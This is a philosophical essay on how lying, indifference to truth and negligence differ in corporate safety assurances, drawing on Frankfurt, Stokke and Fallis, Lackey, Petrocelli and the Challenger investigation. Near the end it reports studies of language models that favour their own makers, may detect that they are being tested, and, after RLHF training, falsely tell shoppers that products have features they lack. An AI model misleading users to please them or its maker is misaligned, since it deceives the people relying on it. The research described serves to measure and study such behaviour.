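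This reply isn't decisive, since Meibauer and some other linguists count deliberately false implications as lies, and experiments suggest that the public doesn't define lying the way philosophers do. But even a lie by implication requires the speaker to believe that what he implies is false. Dev may never have asked himself whether he had grounds for his assurance. If so, he doesn't believe that he lacks them, just as he doesn't believe that his system is dangerous.

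Carla and Dev also differ in what they misrepresent. Kotzee, in *Bullshit Assertion*, distinguishes misrepresenting the world from misrepresenting one's own attitude to it. Carla does both, but Dev misrepresents only his attitude. Benton similarly considers a speaker who means only to present herself as well placed to know something, whether or not she believes it. He finds this objectionable but doesn't call it a lie.

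The reply therefore clears Dev of lying about his product, but not of deceiving people. His listeners may care about that deception as much as they would about a lie, because they rely on him to have checked what he tells them.

### Lying without caring about the truth

So far Carla and Dev have stood for two separate kinds of speaker, but one person can be both, because someone can know that a claim is false without caring that it is. Frankfurt later gave up the idea that the two kinds never overlap. In a 2002 reply to Cohen, he presumed that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is. Some of them also know unwelcome facts about the product, and he concluded that these advertisers are "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

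If the two can overlap, we need to know how often they do. Stokke and Fallis approach this through three liars:

- Jerry has no plans for the evening, but when a friend invites him to dinner he would rather stay at home and watch television. He says that he is having dinner with his mother.
- Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella and knows that he is going to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite.
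- A Fourth of July orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree. Her research has convinced her that the story is false, but she wants to look patriotic and doesn't mind whether anyone believes it.

Most philosophers who work on the subject would say that the orator is both lying and bullshitting, and that Jerry is only lying. Louise is harder to classify. She wants Tom to believe her, as Jerry wants his friend to, but she seems to have picked her story for its effect on sales, much as the orator picked hers for its effect on the crowd.

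Fallis once argued that nearly all ordinary liars are indifferent to the truth because they want something else, such as money. The only exception would be someone who lies for the sake of lying. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, by contrast, holds that a speaker bullshits if her main goal isn't to get people to believe her because they trust her honesty, or if that is her goal but she has no belief about whether her statement is true. On this view, Jerry and Louise aren't bullshitting, because both want to be believed and think their statements are false. Dev is bullshitting whatever his goal was, because he had no belief about whether his statement was true.

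Stokke and Fallis explore a way of separating Louise from Jerry. They suggest that a speaker is not guided by the truth in making a statement if two things hold:

- if she believed the statement was true, she would make it for certain reasons; and
- if she believed it was false, she would make it for the same reasons.

Speakers can be guided by the truth without speaking purely for its sake. People rarely do that, because they also want to comfort, persuade or advise. A truth-guided speaker's reasons for saying something would differ depending on what she believed. Jerry wants to get out of dinner without hurting his friend's feelings, so he falsely says he is seeing his mother. If he really were seeing her, he would say so because it was true. Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella whether or not she believed what she was saying.

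We can apply the same test to the four executives, though Carla needs two rows in the table because we don't know enough about her to tell which liar she resembles. The table also includes Julia, who ran the same checks as Ana because a regulator required them. Julia believes the good results, but she gives her assurance to close a sale with a hospital, and would have given it for the same reason even if the results had been bad.

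| Executive | Reason for saying "safe" if she or he believed it | Reason for saying "safe" if she or he disbelieved it | Truth-guided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | To pass on what her checks found | None: she wouldn't say it | Yes |
| Ben | To pass on what his checks found | None: he wouldn't say it | Yes, though he is wrong |
| Carla, if she is like Jerry | To pass on a good result | To hide the failed tests | Yes, though she lies |
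| Carla, if she is like Louise | To make the launch succeed | To make the launch succeed | No, and she lies |
| Dev | He likes the sound of it | He likes the sound of it | No |
| Julia | To close the sale | To close the sale | No, though she believes what she says |

Calling a liar truth-guided means only that her belief affects why she speaks. Frankfurt made a similar point when he wrote that a liar must keep track of what is true.

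Julia is the most surprising case, because she fails the test even though she has good evidence, believes what she says and happens to be right. Stokke and Fallis call an orator who believes the cherry-tree story but would have told it anyway "only accidentally truthful", and the same is true of Julia. A person can therefore be sincere and indifferent to the truth at once. Farah, who trusts her gut, may be the reverse. She is truth-guided if she would have kept quiet when she felt that the system was dangerous, even though her gut is a poor guide.

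The test depends heavily on how we describe a speaker's reasons. Someone could object that if Louise believed it would rain, she would say so because it was true and merely be glad of the sale. Stokke and Fallis answer that we could still complain, "You're just saying that to sell the umbrella!" The same complaint would sound wrong if made to Jerry on an evening when he really was seeing his mother. But this answer works only because they have already told us what motivates Louise. They also concede that Jerry would arguably be bullshitting if his overriding aim was to avoid the dinner. The clearest cases of speakers who aren't bullshitting are people like Ana, who may want the launch to succeed but would not have given the assurance if she had thought it false.

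The test also gives different results from Stokke and Fallis's 2017 definition. Under that definition, Louise isn't indifferent, because she wants Tom to accept a particular answer to the question about the weather, which she believes is false. Hana, who talked about her company's values when the journalist asked about safety, is indifferent under the 2017 definition because her remarks don't try to answer the question. She isn't indifferent under the newer test, because she had her staff check each remark and would have dropped any that was false. The newer test seems better suited to a flat assurance such as "our system is safe", and the older definition to an evasive reply like Hana's.

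### Failing to take care

The opposite objection is that Dev was simply negligent. Harris (2023), in *The Wrong of Bullshit*, argues that indifference to the truth is wrong only when it is negligent, meaning that the person fails to take the care a reasonable person would take to avoid harming others. It isn't wrong, for example, when a father comforts his grieving daughter by describing an afterlife he knows nothing about.

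Harris takes the idea of negligence from the law and illustrates it with a contractor repairing a roof above a busy street who throws material down without looking. She may be inexperienced, lazy or hoping to hurt someone, but she is negligent in every case because she didn't look. On this view, the indifferent speaker's state of mind doesn't matter either.

Another of Harris's examples is close to a safety assurance. At a departmental potluck, someone asks whether a dish was made with peanut oil. A colleague takes the question for small talk and says no, without knowing or caring. The dish does contain peanut oil, and the person who asked ends up in hospital. The linguist Chris Heffer had argued that speakers are negligent only if their role gives them a special duty to get things right. Harris thinks this example shows otherwise, because the colleague is negligent without having such a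 role. An executive who answers questions about her own product does have that duty, so she would be negligent on either view if she answered the same way.

Harris also claims that Frankfurt's account excuses the worst offenders. Frankfurt thought that habitual bullshitting gradually destroys a person's ability to attend to the facts. Harris argues that a man who has lost that ability can't tell whether he cares about the truth, and he can't hide an indifference he doesn't know he has. Since Frankfurt's bullshitter must hide his indifference, the habitual offender no longer counts as one. Harris compares this to excusing drunk drivers because they have been drinking heavily for years.

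The argument works against the requirement that a bullshitter hide what he is doing, but less well against the requirement that he be indifferent to the truth. A man may lose track of the facts and still know that he never checks them. The drunk-driving comparison also suggests a reply for Frankfurt. We blame the driver partly for choosing to drink, and we could blame the habitual bullshitter for the earlier occasions when he knew what he was doing. Stokke and Fallis's test avoids the problem too, because it depends on whether a speaker's reasons would change with his beliefs, and they can fail to change whether or not he notices.

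Negligence certainly covers Dev, who should have asked about the tests. It also covers Farah, and perhaps Greg, if a reasonable person in his job would have asked whether the briefing's author had read the test reports. Harris would welcome this, believing that gullible people spread far more bullshit than schemers do. Gullible people have no bad motive to give them away, and their friends and families trust them.

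But negligence and indifference can each occur without the other. Farah is negligent, but she wants to be right and thinks she is. Julia is indifferent to the truth, but no one could reasonably accuse her of skipping checks, since hers were as thorough as Ana's. Harris could accept this and conclude that Julia has done nothing wrong. Whether that is so depends on what people who give assurances owe their audience beyond a true and well-supported statement. Harris also allows, in a note, that a contractor who deliberately disregarded the people below would be "doubly blameworthy", so even on the negligence account a person's state of mind can be a separate fault.

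Benton uses "negligent" in a narrower sense that depends on the speaker's state of mind. He calls an assertion reasonable if the speaker believes she knows it is true, negligent if she never considers whether she knows, and vicious if she believes she doesn't know. Dev is negligent in this sense as well. Farah's assurance counts as reasonable because she is convinced that she knows, though few people would call it reasonable in the everyday sense. If Dev had realized that he had no idea whether his system was safe and had given his assurance anyway, it would have been vicious in Benton's terms, and also reckless.

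### The attitude behind the assurance

In *Epistemic Insouciance*, Cassam (2018) examines the attitude that leads people to speak as Dev does. Epistemic insouciance means not caring much whether one's beliefs fit the facts or have good evidence behind them. An insouciant person treats finding evidence as a tedious chore. Cassam's main examples are politicians in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, including a minister who dismissed a question about economists by saying that the people had "had enough of experts".

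Cassam calls bullshit the primary product of insouciance, which is an attitude toward evidence and inquiry rather than an act like lying or bullshitting. Insouciance can have other results, such as a refusal to look at certain evidence. An executive who leaves a test report unopened on her desk for a month may be insouciant about safety before she has said anything about it.

He classes insouciance as an epistemic vice, meaning a trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically gets in the way of knowledge and for which we can criticise a person. People don't usually choose to be insouciant, since the attitude reflects what they care about, but they do normally choose whether to give an assurance. That is one reason to judge the assurance separately from the attitude. Also, a single indifferent statement like Dev's doesn't necessarily reveal a vice.

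Insouciance can also lead to either a careless assertion or an indifferent one. Farah seemed insouciant when she dismissed the test reports as if they couldn't matter, but she formed a belief and reported it, so her assertion was careless. Dev had the same attitude but didn't form a belief, so Dev's assertion was indifferent.

Cassam contrasts insouciance with what the philosopher Jason Baehr calls epistemic malevolence, active opposition to other people's knowledge. His example is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s paid scientists to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The industry cared very much about the evidence, and many of its executives gave up smoking when they saw it. Cassam concludes that those who carried out this strategy were lying about the dangers, not bullshitting. In other cases he finds it hard to tell the two vices apart. Leave campaigners claimed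 that Britain sent £350 million a week to the European Union, ignoring the money that came back, and he thinks it may be too generous to attribute this to a lack of concern.

### Where indifference stands apart

Neither lying nor carelessness fully explains Dev's assurance. He had no belief about his system to hide, so he wasn't lying about it by the traditional definition. He was careless, but more care wouldn't have changed his answer, because he chose it for how it sounded. Farah, by contrast, might have answered differently if someone had made her read the test reports.

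In other speakers, indifference can overlap with lying or sincerity. Carla may be both lying and indifferent, if she would have used the same line to sell a system she trusted. Julia is both sincere and indifferent. Indifference therefore seems better understood as a fact about why someone makes a statement than as a third kind of statement alongside lies and errors. It can accompany a lie, a sincere belief or no belief at all. Frankfurt's sharp contrast between the liar and the bullshitter holds between Dev and Carla if she resembles Jerry, but not if she resembles Louise.

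## Why do companies issue assurances that nobody has checked?

Dev's indifference explains why he used his line about safety without checking it, but not why the launch script needed such a line or why nobody else at the company checked it.

### Speaking beyond one's knowledge

Frankfurt thought people speak this way whenever their "obligations or opportunities to speak" about a topic exceed their knowledge of it. Public figures are often in this position, either because others demand answers or because they like to talk. He also blamed the belief that citizens of a democracy should have an opinion about everything. He didn't claim that the problem was getting worse. People communicate more than they used to, but the proportion of bullshit may not have grown.

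He also suspected a deeper cause: philosophical doubt about whether anyone can know how things really are. People who have this doubt may give up on being correct and try to be sincere instead. An executive does something similar when a journalist asks how often her product fails and she replies that she cares passionately about safety, though philosophical doubt is probably not her reason.

Dev could easily have learned more, since his engineers had the test reports. Kirsten, another executive, can't find out whether her system is safe in the long run, because people will use it for years and nobody has worked out how to measure the effects of such long use. If she says "our system is safe" because the journalist expects an answer, her mistake is in what she says, not in failing to check. She should have said, for example, that the system passed the existing tests and that nobody has a test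 for long use.

Frankfurt therefore goes too far when he calls bullshit "unavoidable" in these circumstances. Kirsten can talk about a risk she doesn't understand without pretending to understand it. It is harder to explain why leaders don't do this more often.

Christensen, Kärreman and Rasche (2019), in *Bullshit and Organization Studies*, suggest that managers have to describe futures that don't exist yet, often with help from public relations staff, and that their plans succeed only if other people have confidence in them. A manager who admits that she set a goal without fully understanding the subject may seem more credible at first, but she risks discouraging people whose jobs or money depend on the company. The paper's example is the brewer Carlsberg, which announced a goal of reducing irresponsible drinking to zero.

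Christensen and colleagues report the defence that when a company describes itself as better than it is, employees and campaigners can hold it to that standard. That may be true of Carlsberg's goal, which everyone understands to be about the future. But it is a poor defence of a safety assurance, because someone who relies on a product today gains nothing from the maker's hope that it will be safe later.

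### Petrocelli's experiments

The psychologist John Petrocelli tested part of Frankfurt's explanation in two experiments published in 2018. He defined bullshitting as communicating with little or no concern for truth, evidence or established knowledge. According to Poynter (2018), he avoided the word with participants because he doubted that people would readily admit to doing it.

The first experiment had 594 participants, whom Petrocelli recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk. They read about Jim, a city council candidate who had pulled out of the race, and then had the chance to list five possible reasons for his decision. They thought the study was about how people explain each other's behaviour. Petrocelli varied three things:

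- **Knowledge:** half the participants first read 13 facts about Jim, such as that he liked to be admired.
- **Obligation:** half read that they didn't have to give any reasons if they didn't want to.
- **Audience:** half read that judges who knew Jim extremely well would score their reasons.

Afterwards, the participants rated how much a concern for evidence had guided each of their reasons. Jarrett (2018) reports in *The results are in from the first study* that people admitted to more bullshitting when they had no facts about Jim, when they felt obliged to answer, and when the judges didn't know him.

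Feeling obliged to answer had a stronger effect than whether the judges knew Jim. Quartz's *Are you inadvertently encouraging your colleagues to bullshit you?* reports that people who felt obliged bullshitted only slightly less when the judges knew him. People who felt no obligation and expected judges who knew Jim bullshitted least. But most of those who felt no obligation and expected judges who didn't know him still gave imagined reasons, which fits the suggestion in Frankfurt's phrase that opportunity can be enough.

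In the second experiment, psychology undergraduates (234 according to Poynter, 180 according to Quartz) explained their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group knew nothing about who would read their answers. The others expected the reader to be a sociology professor with expertise in these issues, and were told that he agreed with them, that he disagreed or nothing about his opinion. Students admitted to more bullshitting if they expected no professor or one who agreed with them, and to the least if they expected one who disagreed. Schley (2018), in *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*, adds that students also held back when they didn't know the professor's view. So the professor's expertise did little to deter students who thought he agreed with them.

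An executive at a product launch is under pressure to answer questions, and most of her listeners know less about the product than her staff do. Petrocelli's results suggest that she would take more care in front of a sceptical expert, but that a friendly expert would make little difference.

There are reasons to be cautious about Petrocelli's results. Participants scored their own answers, and Jarrett regrets that nobody else assessed them. In the first experiment, people who had read no facts about Jim had almost no evidence to use, so it is not surprising that they reported using little. The instructions also asked for possible reasons, which made the task rather like a bull session, where people openly try out ideas. Petrocelli's measure seems closer to carelessness about evidence, as Briciu describes it, than to an indifference to truth that the speaker hides.

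Janičík and Čavojová (2025) raise a further doubt about laboratory measures in *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter*. They asked 390 adults how well they knew ten concepts, four of which, including "subjunctive scaling", were invented. The participants also tried to explain the invented concepts and reported how often they bullshitted in daily life. Those who reported doing it often were not significantly more likely to claim knowledge they lacked, and their explanations were neither more nor less convincing. The study compared people rather than situations, so it doesn't contradict Petrocelli, but it suggests that behaviour in such tasks is a poor guide to how someone talks at work. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, describes Petrocelli's later experiments, which concern the effect of bullshit on listeners rather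 than its causes.

Company leaders also differ from these participants. Someone answering an online survey about a stranger has nothing to lose and no way of finding out more. An executive may have her reputation and a large bonus at stake, and she may also have lawyers to warn her and engineers she can ask. The finding about obligation probably applies best to executives, because they are likely to be under more pressure to answer. But we can't tell from the experiments how an executive would respond to that pressure when she could find out the answer before speaking.

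### Why colleagues let it pass

Usually someone in the company knows enough to object. Christensen and colleagues suggest many reasons why employees who recognise bullshit say nothing. They may be afraid, polite or simply uninterested, or they may not know whether their colleagues have noticed it too. Objecting also takes effort, because whoever objects then has to discuss the matter seriously. Some people even enjoy having seen through it and would rather keep that to themselves. Their example is the slogan of Copenhagen Business School, where all three worked: "where University means Business". When they mentioned it to other academics there, people typically smiled knowingly and changed the subject.

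Employees may also think that objecting is pointless. Psych Safety's *The Relationship Between Organizational Dissent and Organizational Bullshit* (2026) summarises a survey of 424 American employees. Those who thought their organisation cared less about the truth were less likely to say that they voiced disagreement to their superiors. The proposed explanation is that people stop bringing evidence to leaders who don't seem to use it, and complain to colleagues or work around the problem instead. If so, a leader's indifference could keep her from hearing doubts that would have corrected her. But the survey recorded employees' perceptions at a single time, so perhaps the influence runs the other way, and people who rarely speak up come to believe that nobody would listen.

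Other employees may admire this kind of talk. The psychologist Shane Littrell built a scale to measure how impressive people find corporate jargon, using four studies with 1,018 participants, according to Fortune (2026). People who found it more impressive did worse on a test of workplace decision-making. They also rated their supervisors as more charismatic and visionary, and were more likely to spread jargon themselves, according to The Health Care Blog (2026). Littrell worries about a cycle in which these employees help promote leaders who use jargon. He studied the audience rather than the leaders, so the claim about promotion is conjecture. His scale also measures reactions to buzzwords, so his findings may not apply to a plain assurance such as "our system is safe."

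André Spicer's *Playing the Bullshit Game* (2020) comes closer to explaining a plain sentence like Dev's. It argues that bullshitting is a social practice that people take up to belong to a group, get things done in it and reinforce their identity. The practice can spread from a small group to a whole organisation or industry. On this view, the launch script may have included a line about safety simply because every other company's script had one.

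### Whose state of mind counts?

Several people often handle a company's assurance. Suppose Magda leads a team of engineers who doubt that their company's system is safe, because two tests gave results they can't explain. They haven't concluded that it is dangerous, and Magda says all this in a report. Luis, in the press office, drafts the launch statement and writes "our system is safe", as he did for the last three launches. Noor, the chief executive, assumes that nobody would give her a statement the engineers hadn't approved, and reads it out in good faith.

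Noor believes what she says, so she isn't lying. She resembles Greg, who trusted a briefing, and whether she was careless depends on how much a chief executive ought to ask. Luis wrote the sentence but didn't say it to the public. Magda has doubts but hasn't made the assurance. Yet Noor's sincerity would hardly comfort a customer who learned about the two tests, because the customer was relying on the company, not on Noor's personal opinion.

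Many philosophers accept that a company can make a statement through a spokesperson who doesn't share its view. Jennifer Lackey mentions in *Group Belief* that reporters asked the White House press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether the Trump administration believed in climate change. They wanted the administration's position, not hers. If Noor was speaking for her company like this, we need to know what the company believed. Hyska (2023) notes in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that, on Lackey's view, a group must be capable of belief before it can lie or be responsible for lying.

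One popular theory holds that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to accept as the group's view, even if none of them believes it personally. A philosophy department could therefore believe that Jane Smith is its best applicant although no member thinks so. Lackey objects, on Oxford University Press's blog, that this theory can't account for the lies groups often tell. Suppose that the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for financial reasons, to adopt the position that it is safe, and then announce it. According to the theory, the company believes its announcement and so isn't lying, which seems plainly wrong. The theory has the same trouble with group bullshit, because the company would also count as sincere if the directors had agreed to call smoking safe because it suited the company, without caring whether it was true. Notre Dame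 Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book, finds the objection compelling.

A related case in The Philosophers' Magazine involves a tobacco company where everyone knows about the research linking its products to lung cancer and thinks the dangers give the company a reason to print warning labels. But none of them would accept this as the company's view, because of the money and the legal risk. If only accepted views counted, the company could get rid of unwelcome evidence by declining to accept it, and Noor's company could do the same with Magda's report.

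Lackey ties a group's beliefs more closely to what its members really think. On her account, which M-Phi's *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out, a group believes something if and only if two conditions hold:

- a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, meaning roughly the members with authority over the matter; and
- those members' grounds for believing it, when added together, are not substantively incoherent.

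A group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive, and bullshits when it makes a statement without caring whether it is true. Under these definitions, the tobacco company is a liar, since its directors all believe that smoking is dangerous.

Noor's company is harder to judge because the answer depends on who counts as an operative member. If only the senior managers do, the company believes that its system is safe, because they all believe this and their grounds don't conflict. If the engineers count too, the company still isn't lying, because the engineers have doubts but don't believe the system is dangerous. The company may still count as believing the assurance if the managers make up a significant percentage of the group. The second condition applies only to the grounds of people who believe the statement, so it excludes Magda's two unexplained tests.

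One objection is that a company could then keep its assurances sincere by keeping doubters away from decisions. Lackey could reply that anyone whose job is to assess safety is an operative member on that question, whatever their formal role. But suppose Magda's team had concluded that the system was dangerous, while the managers still thought it safe. If each group was large enough, the company would seem to believe both things, and it would be unclear whether Noor's statement was the company's lie.

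The title of M-Phi's article suggests another response, that groups can believe things in more than one sense. Noor's company may believe its system is safe in the sense that this is its official position, but not in the sense that the people who studied the question think so. The second sense matters more for a safety assurance because listeners expect the company to pass on what its experts found.

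### Indifferent people and indifferent processes

Knowing what the company believed still wouldn't tell us whether it cared about the truth. Suppose that Luis expected the engineers to object if the draft was wrong, Magda expected the press office to read her report, and Noor assumed that both of them had done their jobs. But the report went into a folder that the press office never opens, and only lawyers checking for trademark problems reviewed the draft. All three cared whether the statement was true, and any of them would have stopped it if they had known that the system was dangerous, but Noor would have read out the same sentence even if every test had failed.

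The process that produced her statement was indifferent, meaning that nothing the company learned about safety would have changed what it said. In Dev's case, the person is indifferent. If he worked at a company that required Magda's signature on every safety statement, he would care no more about the truth than he does now, but the public would hear his assurance only when the tests supported it. Listeners could reasonably rely on his assertion even though it would still be indifferent.

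This distinction resembles Stokke and Fallis's test for whether a speaker is truth-guided. But a process has no reasons or beliefs, so we have to ask whether the statement would change depending on what people in the company discover. Careful testing doesn't ensure that it would, since Julia would have given the hospital the same assurance whatever her checks had found.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how conscientious people can end up in such a process. Christensen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that phrases such as "acceptable risk" had become so routine at NASA that they no longer signalled danger. She rejected the theory that amoral managers had deliberately broken the rules. Such phrases could cause the same problem for engineers in a company like Noor's, even if the press office read every report, because Luis may think a doubt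 recorded as an "accepted risk" has already been settled.

It is debatable whether an indifferent process makes the company itself indifferent. A company has no feelings about the truth beyond those of its members, so perhaps it cares only if it has procedures that let bad news change its statements. But "indifferent" suggests an attitude, and a coordination failure that nobody noticed seems more like negligence. The answer probably depends on what the people in charge knew. If Noor had known for years that the press office never consulted the engineers and had done nothing about it, the indifference would be partly hers.

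Some writers hold the wider organisation or culture responsible. City St George's (2021) quotes Spicer as saying that employers are responsible for encouraging an open and honest workplace so that bullshitting doesn't spread. *A Thomistic Theory of Bullshit* (2022) goes further and treats widespread cultural indifference to truth as a structural sin, a condition in which people accept and even expect disregard for the truth. This helps explain why Luis might copy an old sentence without feeling he was doing anything wrong. It doesn't establish who should have fixed the process, though a company can usually work that out.

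An AI company's own system may also make statements about the company that nobody there has drafted or read. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, while other models graded how favourable the answers were. They measured favouritism towards a model's own maker on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible), adjusting for how positive each model was in general and how damaging each story was. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism, though these models may have been better at detecting that they were in a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies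 intended the favouritism, caused it by accident (for example, by training models on their employees' writing), or whether the models developed it independently. They also studied controversies in general rather than safety assurances, and favouritism is not the same as indifference to truth, which other researchers have tried to measure in language models with a score called the Bullshit Index. But favouritism this slight is hard to see in any one answer, so a company that reviewed its chatbot's statements one at a time could easily miss it.

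## How can an outsider tell indifference from lying and from error?

To tell Ben, Carla and Dev apart, a journalist needs to know what happened inside their companies before and after they spoke. Emails, test reports and former employees can sometimes show her this, but most of what she finds will fit more than one state of mind.

Evidence favours one explanation over another if it is more likely under the first. Suppose an executive never opened the test report. If 90% of speakers like Dev would leave it unopened, but only 10% of liars like Carla would, finding it unopened multiplies the odds of indifference against lying by nine. It doesn't help distinguish Dev from Farah, who trusts her gut and might be just as likely to leave the report unopened.

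### What to look for inside the company

Investigators usually start with what the speaker had been told. If Carla's inbox contains the failed tests and her reply to the engineer who sent them, an innocent mistake is hard to believe and a lie is more likely. If it contains good results, that is evidence that she was sincere. If it contains nothing about safety, indifference or carelessness is more likely than lying, because she could lie only by contradicting a belief she held.

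This evidence can mislead mainly because people don't believe everything they are told. An executive may receive two hundred pages and read only the summary, or read a warning and think the engineer is wrong. After an accident, investigators can easily find the one warning that proved right and overlook fifty others that came to nothing. A speaker who knew the facts may still have been indifferent to them, like Louise, who would have talked about the rain in Chicago whatever she believed.

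A failure to ask about a product's safety is better evidence of indifference. People who want to tell the truth about a product normally try to find out about it first. If an executive questioned her engineers before the launch and her assurance turned out to be false, she probably made an honest error or lied. If she asked them nothing, she was more likely indifferent or careless.

But Greg asked no questions because he trusted a colleague's briefing, and chief executives have to rely on other people for most of what they say. Someone else may avoid asking because she suspects the answer is bad. From outside, this wilful ignorance looks much like Dev's lack of interest, although someone avoiding an answer plainly cares what it is. An email asking the engineers not to put their doubts in writing would help tell the two apart. Thorough checks can also mislead an outsider, since Julia's had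 no influence on what she told the hospital.

An investigator can also compare a company's successive statements with the evidence it had at the time. If the results got worse and the company added a warning, somebody there was paying attention to the truth. If the wording stayed the same through good results and bad, that favours indifference, since a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no reason to change it when the evidence changes. If the wording changed only to avoid mentioning the bad news, that favours lying, or at least deliberate misleading, because a person who deletes the one sentence that would reveal a failed test probably knows about the test.

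Unchanging wording is weak evidence if it was vague to begin with. In *Disasters and Disclosures*, Langevoort (2019) describes lawsuits that followed the 2015 collapse of the Fundão dam in Brazil. Investors sued the dam's joint owners, the mining companies Vale and BHP Billiton, separately in New York for praising their commitment to safety while allegedly knowing that the dam was at risk. Vale's officials had said that they sought "nothing less than zero harm", and BHP's that the health and safety of their people came first. The judge in the Vale case dismissed such statements as puffery, too empty to mislead a reasonable investor. Within a few months of that ruling, the judge in the BHP case held that similar statements could mislead, partly because the company had stressed mine safety "over and over and over", which suggested that it knew investors cared.

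The judges' disagreement shows how little one can infer from general statements, although neither judge was deciding whether the speakers were indifferent. Officials can say that they seek zero harm whatever condition a dam is in, so they would have had no need to change that statement whether or not they cared if it was true.

Finally, an outsider can often see whether the speaker later corrected the assurance. Ben would presumably want to tell people once he learned of the fault in his system, so a prompt, voluntary correction favours honest error. Silence from a speaker who has learned the truth favours lying or indifference, but it doesn't distinguish well between the two. Carla would keep quiet so that people go on believing something false, and Dev would do so because he never thinks about the matter again.

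Corrections can mislead an outsider when a newspaper is about to publish the facts anyway, since even a liar then has a reason to publish them first. So can silence, if nobody has told the speaker about the fault or if lawyers have advised a sincere executive to say nothing during a lawsuit. Silence may also be weak evidence about the original statement, because someone can make an honest error in March and cover it up in June.

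### Measuring indifference over many statements

An outsider with only one statement has to guess what the speaker would have said if the evidence had been different, but with many statements she can look at what the speaker did say when it was different. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) devised a score for doing this with language models, called the Bullshit Index. They had good reason not to rely on wording alone, because when they asked people to label AI answers for faults such as empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

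The index uses two facts about each statement:

- *p* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to the statement's being true.
- *y* is what the model tells the user: 1 if it claims that the statement is true, and 0 if it claims that the statement is false.

The formula is:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average of *p* over statements the model claimed were true, and μ₀ is the average over those it claimed were false. The standard deviation of *p* is σ, and *q* is the share of statements the model claimed were true. The correlation between belief and claim is r, which runs from −1 to 1. The vertical bars remove any minus sign.

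Imagine four speakers who each have four products and the same private opinions about them. Two products seem safe to them and two don't. σ is about 0.354 for all four speakers, and *q* is 0.5 for the first three.

| | Confidence that it is safe | Honest speaker | Consistent liar | Indifferent speaker | Speaker who always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0.9 | Safe | Not safe | Safe | Safe |
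| Product 2 | 0.8 | Safe | Not safe | Not safe | Safe |
| Product 3 | 0.2 | Not safe | Safe | Not safe | Safe |
| Product 4 | 0.1 | Not safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| μ₁ − μ₀ | | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | No value |
| r | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | No value |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | No value |

The honest speaker and the liar both score close to 0 because each consults her beliefs when deciding what to say, much as Frankfurt thought. The sign of r distinguishes the two. The indifferent speaker scores 1 because her claims are unrelated to her beliefs. A sincerely mistaken speaker also gets a low score, because the index measures how her claims relate to her beliefs, not to the facts.

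Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for answers people like. They had models act as shopping assistants for customers who wanted a particular feature, such as a type of screen. The model's instructions listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or didn't mention it. Before training, a version of Meta's Llama 3 claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it was listed as absent and 20.9% of those where it wasn't mentioned. After training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

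Training changed the models' estimates of what was true much less than it changed how closely their answers followed those estimates, which counts against error as the explanation. But the trained model wasn't wholly indifferent, since it claimed the feature in 97.8% of the cases where the product had it and 67.9% of the cases where it didn't. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's systems. Some critics deny that a language model has beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to each answer when it has to choose from a list, which they consider close enough to a belief.

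The last column of the table shows a serious problem with using the index on companies. If a speaker always says "safe", we can't calculate μ₀ or a correlation, because both require some variation in what she says. Dev, the obvious example of an indifferent speaker, might therefore get no score. We could give every such speaker a 1, but that would be unfair to Ana if she had only launched products she had good reason to think were safe.

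Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, two OpenAI models, but used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. A perfectly honest model would have admitted the flaw every time, so its claims would not have varied and it would have had no score. When what a speaker should believe varies so little, a score near 1 is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks.

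The consistent liar in the table is also unusual, since she tells the public that her safe products are dangerous. An executive who lies to increase sales calls all her products safe, even the unsafe ones. Liang and colleagues warn that a low score can come from systematic lying, but in business I expect the opposite confusion to be more common, with liars looking exactly like Dev.

To calculate something similar for a company, an investigator would need safety estimates for each product that the people responsible wrote down before the public statement. She would also need a record of the times when the company delayed a product, warned about it or refused to vouch for it, because otherwise every *y* would be 1. Few companies are likely to keep such records, and employees who expect outsiders to read their estimates may adjust them to match the press release. The investigator would also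 have to decide whose estimates to use, the same problem that arose with Magda's engineers and Noor's managers. She would probably have too few statements, too. With only ten, even a correlation of 0.6 would fall just short of the usual statistical threshold for ruling out chance.

### The Challenger estimates

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000.

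Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years (more precisely, about 274) and expect to lose only one. By the engineers' figure, NASA would lose three or four shuttles a year if it launched daily.

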